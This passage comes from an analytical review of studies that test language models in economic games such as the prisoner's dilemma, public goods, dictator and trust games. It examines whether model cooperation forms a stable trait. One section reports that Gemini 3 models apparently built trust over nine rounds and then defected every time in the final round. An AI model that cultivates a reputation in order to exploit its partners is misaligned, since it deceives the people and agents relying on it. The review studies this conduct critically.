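| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 72 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 62 | 42 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 56 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 50 | 37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 53 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 31 | 2 |

Adjusting for partners' cooperation shrinks the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 32 points to 12. This overcorrects, because a cooperative model earns some of its partners' cooperation, especially from tit-for-tat. The adjustment also omits the first round, in which Opus always cooperated. Affonso takes the gap between Anthropic's cheap and expensive models as a sign that the company's training makes more capable models more cooperative, but part of that gap probably comes from the choice of partners. GPT-5 Nano ranks last with or without the adjustment.

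Having only one trial per combination is a smaller problem for the overall score than for individual games, because each frontier model still has between 56 and 90 trials across the ten games. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's overall score is 63.8 to 79.3 percent. The design lists 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma but only three general ones for games without strategies of their own, so a frontier model may have played each public goods game about three times. In a factor analysis with one column per game, the rows for the nine frontier models would have very noisy entries. Affonso also planned to check robustness with cover stories, changed goals and personality prompts, but did not run these checks at scale.

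Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. Grouping the 25 published cooperation rates by developer accounts for about 40 percent of their variance. Seven groups formed at random would account for 25 percent on average, and with so few models the difference is not statistically significant. Rates also vary widely within developers, from 1.5 to 53.7 percent for OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8 percent for Google's.

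The rate varied widely between generations of models from the same company. It fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but was 48.4 percent for GPT-5.4, a larger and later model. It rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A successor is therefore a new individual for this purpose, and comparing it with its predecessor does not test stability over time.

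### Cooperation in the last round

In a game of known length, defecting in the last round cannot provoke retaliation, so that round is the part of Affonso's data most like a one-shot game. People cooperate in the last round about 10 to 20 percent of the time. The supplement gives the rates for nine models.

| Model | First round, % | Ninth round, % | Tenth and last round, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
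| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both cooperated in more than half of the ninth rounds, but Gemini then defected every time, while Claude continued much as before. Affonso describes the Claude pattern as cooperation for its own sake and the Gemini pattern as building a reputation to exploit it at the end. This account fits the written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models, which discussed trust and reputation until the ninth round, then strategy and defection. Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models might instead not be inclined to work backward from the end of the game.

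This difference resembles the one between altruistic and strategic cooperation in Böckler, Tusche and Singer's study of people, and it is lost when scores are averaged over ten rounds. A drawback of using last-round cooperation as a column is that, among these nine models, it separates four Claude models from the other five. Any factor that depended heavily on it would therefore be close to a comparison between Anthropic's models and the rest, like the "Claude" component in Epoch AI's ability tests.

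### Whether the games go together

Affonso reports that trust follows a pattern parallel to cooperation. The trust index combines three games, including the standard trust game, and ranges from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The published tables give only the average trust for each developer, so they can't be used to calculate the correlation between trust and cooperation across the 25 models. The averages do allow a much cruder check.

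| Developer | Models | Average cooperation, % | Average trust index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4 | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8 | 0.41 |
| Google | 6 | 32.2 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3 | 0.40 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9 | 0.59 |

Across the seven developers, cooperation and trust correlate at 0.09, with an interval from −0.71 to 0.79. The correlation is 0.79 (−0.07 to 0.98) without Meta and −0.42 without Anthropic. Weighting each developer by its number of models gives 0.73. For three developers, the cooperation average differs by one to five points from the average of their models' published rates, but correcting this changes the unweighted correlation across all seven only from 0.09 to 0.12.

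The answer therefore depends on how much weight Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, deserves. It had the highest average for trust and the lowest for cooperation. It was also the only model to cooperate more often after its partner defected (22.2 percent) than after its partner cooperated (14.3 percent). Affonso notes that this pattern matches no known strategy.

One possible cause is confusion about what the letters meant. According to the supplement, the letter that stood for cooperation could change from one round to the next, so a model would have to work out from the payoffs what each letter had meant in earlier rounds. A model that failed to do so would respond to its partner's moves almost at random. This wouldn't affect the trust game in the same way, because players there choose amounts. If that is the explanation, Llama's row reflects how it read the task more than its disposition, and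 the correlation without Meta is the better guide. According to the paper, the data from Affonso's trials are public, so researchers could check this and calculate the correlations model by model.

The supplement reports two behaviors for every model: cooperation after a partner's cooperation, and cooperation after a partner's defection. A model that generally likes to benefit others should be above average on both. Across the 25 models, the two correlate at −0.18, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.24, and at −0.03 without Llama, so they seem to be unrelated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8 percent of its partners' cooperative moves but after only 4.5 percent of their defections, and Gemini 3 Flash after 83.6 and 0.3 percent. The cooperation score mostly measures reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate with cooperators. The dictator game involves no reciprocity, so a high score does not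 necessarily predict much giving there.

Bargaining may be separate from cooperation, although the evidence is inconsistent. Affonso concludes that a model that cooperates 70 percent of the time does not demand less than others, because demands stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 of the total whatever the cooperation rate. But these figures come from games between models, which only the 16 cheaper models played, and none of those cooperated more than 56.8 percent of the time. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent in the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a share and get nothing if the claims exceed the total. OpenAI's newest models demanded more, and they offered less in the ultimatum game. The most cooperative developer's models therefore appear to bargain more modestly as well. The tables don't give individual models' demands and offers, so the question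 remains open.

The study includes a principal component analysis with the 25 models as rows, which is the closest thing here to a factor analysis of a whole battery of games. The first component explains 24.8 percent of the variance and the second explains 10.1 percent. Each column pairs a game with a measure, such as how varied or how consistent a model's choices were, its first-round rate, or its change in the last round. Five measures in 38 games would make up to 190 columns. With 25 independent models, noise alone could produce a first component that explains about 7 percent of the variance. That figure rises to about 20 percent if the models carried only as much information as seven independent ones, so the first component is probably real.

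The first component in Affonso's analysis does not necessarily measure cooperation. A model that always cooperates is as consistent as one that always defects, so measures of variety and consistency give both the same scores. Affonso describes the first component as overall "behavioural intensity" and the second as separating games by their strategic structure, but also says that the two fit a division into prosociality and strategic competence. A direct test for a cooperative phenotype would use one column per game, scored so that a higher number always means giving up more to benefit someone else.

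### One-shot games and reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used the right kind of game but few models. They tested one ordinary model and one reasoning model from each of three developers, and all of these models are now old. Each model played three cooperation games and three punishment games once in each of 100 trials. The table shows the results of the cooperation games. Dictator giving is the average share of the endowment given away.

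| Model | Dictator: % given | Prisoner's dilemma: % cooperating | Public goods: % contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |

Across the six models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game correlates at 0.99. Dictator giving correlates at 0.64 with the prisoner's dilemma and 0.74 with the public goods game. A cooperative phenotype would produce correlations like these, and the three reasoning models rank in the same order in all three games. But with only six models, the confidence interval around 0.64 runs from −0.36 to 0.95. A one-factor fit also gives the public goods game a communality of 1.15, which is impossible because a factor cannot explain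 more than all of the variance. DeepSeek-V3 does not fit the pattern, since it split its money almost equally as a dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between ordinary and reasoning models. Li and Shirado also tested this contrast within GPT-4o. The model contributed in 96 percent of public goods games when it answered directly. The rate fell by about 60 percent when it had to work through the decision in five or six steps, and was 33 percent with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision had nearly the same effect. Differences in deliberation can therefore make cooperation correlate across games even if the models care about others equally. For this reason alone, a sample that mixes the two kinds of model could produce a strong "cooperation" factor. Subtracting each group's average from its models'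 scores would test this, but there are only three models of each kind, far too few to analyze.

These models differ from people most clearly in how they punish. In the third-party punishment game, a bystander can pay to penalize someone who treated another player badly. GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. In the second-party version, where the victim pays, the rates were 13 and 4 percent. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning model, which punished in 100 percent of both second-party and third-party games. The reasoning model did so in 74 percent of second-party games and 81 percent of third-party games. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished less than its non-reasoning model in the second-party game but more in the third-party and ultimatum games.

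Where cooperation and punishment fell together, Li and Shirado interpret the decline as a withdrawal from every costly effort on behalf of others, in line with economic self-interest. In people, cooperation and punishment are largely separate, so a factor that includes both would look more like a dimension running from following social norms to calculating payoffs than like the human trait. A researcher who left punishment out of the battery would miss this difference. In the fine-tuned versions studied by Hunter and colleagues, cooperation also loaded unexpectedly, with honesty and rule-following instead of with caring about others.

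Repeated play also changes the scores. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by contributing 95 percent of the time and o1 about 20 percent. The gap closed over the rounds, and the overall contribution rate settled below 50 percent. A cooperation rate averaged over those rounds would reflect a model's partners as well as the model itself, and Affonso's two sets of partners raise the same problem.

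### Consistency within one game

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, studied one game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in more detail than the others. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times, rather than observing full games. This gives a model's whole strategy, including how it would respond to partners it never played. Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41 of 50 trials.

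The strategies then diverged. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after being exploited. GPT-4o cooperated after mutual cooperation and defected after every other outcome. Llama 3.3 70B was more forgiving and cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after being exploited. Games between models that begin by cooperating would not show these differences, because they never reach any outcome but mutual cooperation. When the models played one another for ten rounds with a known end, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round.

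Pal and colleagues then varied the game and concluded that no model was fully consistent across the tasks, meaning that its behavior agreed with intuition, theory and human behavior. For example, cooperation should fall as the game becomes more likely to end after each round, because players have less to gain from future cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4 instead used the same strategy whether the chance of ending was 1 percent or 50 percent. It also kept that strategy at every cost of cooperation except the highest.

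The prompt easily overrode the models' tendency to cooperate regardless of incentives, which a personality researcher might read as evidence of a trait because it is at least stable. Adding the sentence "Think about winning" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, while GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated under some conditions. All five switched to defection when told to exploit the other player as much as possible, which is closer to following instructions than to a change of character.

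The variations all concern one game, so the study does not test whether cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma predicts giving or trust.

### The same models in different studies

Three models appear in both Affonso's study and Li and Shirado's. If a model's cooperativeness were a stable trait, the three should rank in the same order in both studies.

| Model | Li and Shirado, one-shot prisoner's dilemma, % | Li and Shirado, one-shot public goods, % | Affonso, ten repeated cooperation games, % |
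|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 36.6 |

The order of the three models is reversed, but this would happen by chance one time in six, so the reversal alone proves little. The size of the change for Gemini 2.0 Flash is harder to attribute to chance. Repetition does not explain it, because repeated play normally gives a model more reason to cooperate, and Gemini cooperated in only 12.8 percent of Affonso's first rounds. The studies differed in wording, option labels and payoffs, and the developer may also have changed the model without changing its name.

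Results for Llama 3.3 70B conflict in a similar way. In Pal and colleagues' study, it always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, while in Affonso's it cooperated after only 14.3 percent of its partners' cooperative moves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the same model contributed 94 percent of its tokens to the public good. Pal and colleagues always used the letter L for cooperation and R for defection, while Affonso changed the letters. A preference for L could have raised cooperation in Pal and colleagues' study, but it could not fully explain the results, because Llama's answers also varied with the outcome of the previous round.

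The rank order of Brocklebank's participants stayed nearly the same over two weeks. No one seems to have estimated the equivalent figure for language models, which would be the correlation between models' cooperation scores on two complete batteries of the same games, each written by different researchers. Researchers could estimate it by giving the same 25 or more models Li and Shirado's six one-shot games and Affonso's ten cooperation games, each in two independently worded versions. The same data would show whether giving, trust and cooperation correlate across models and whether punishment varies separately from them.
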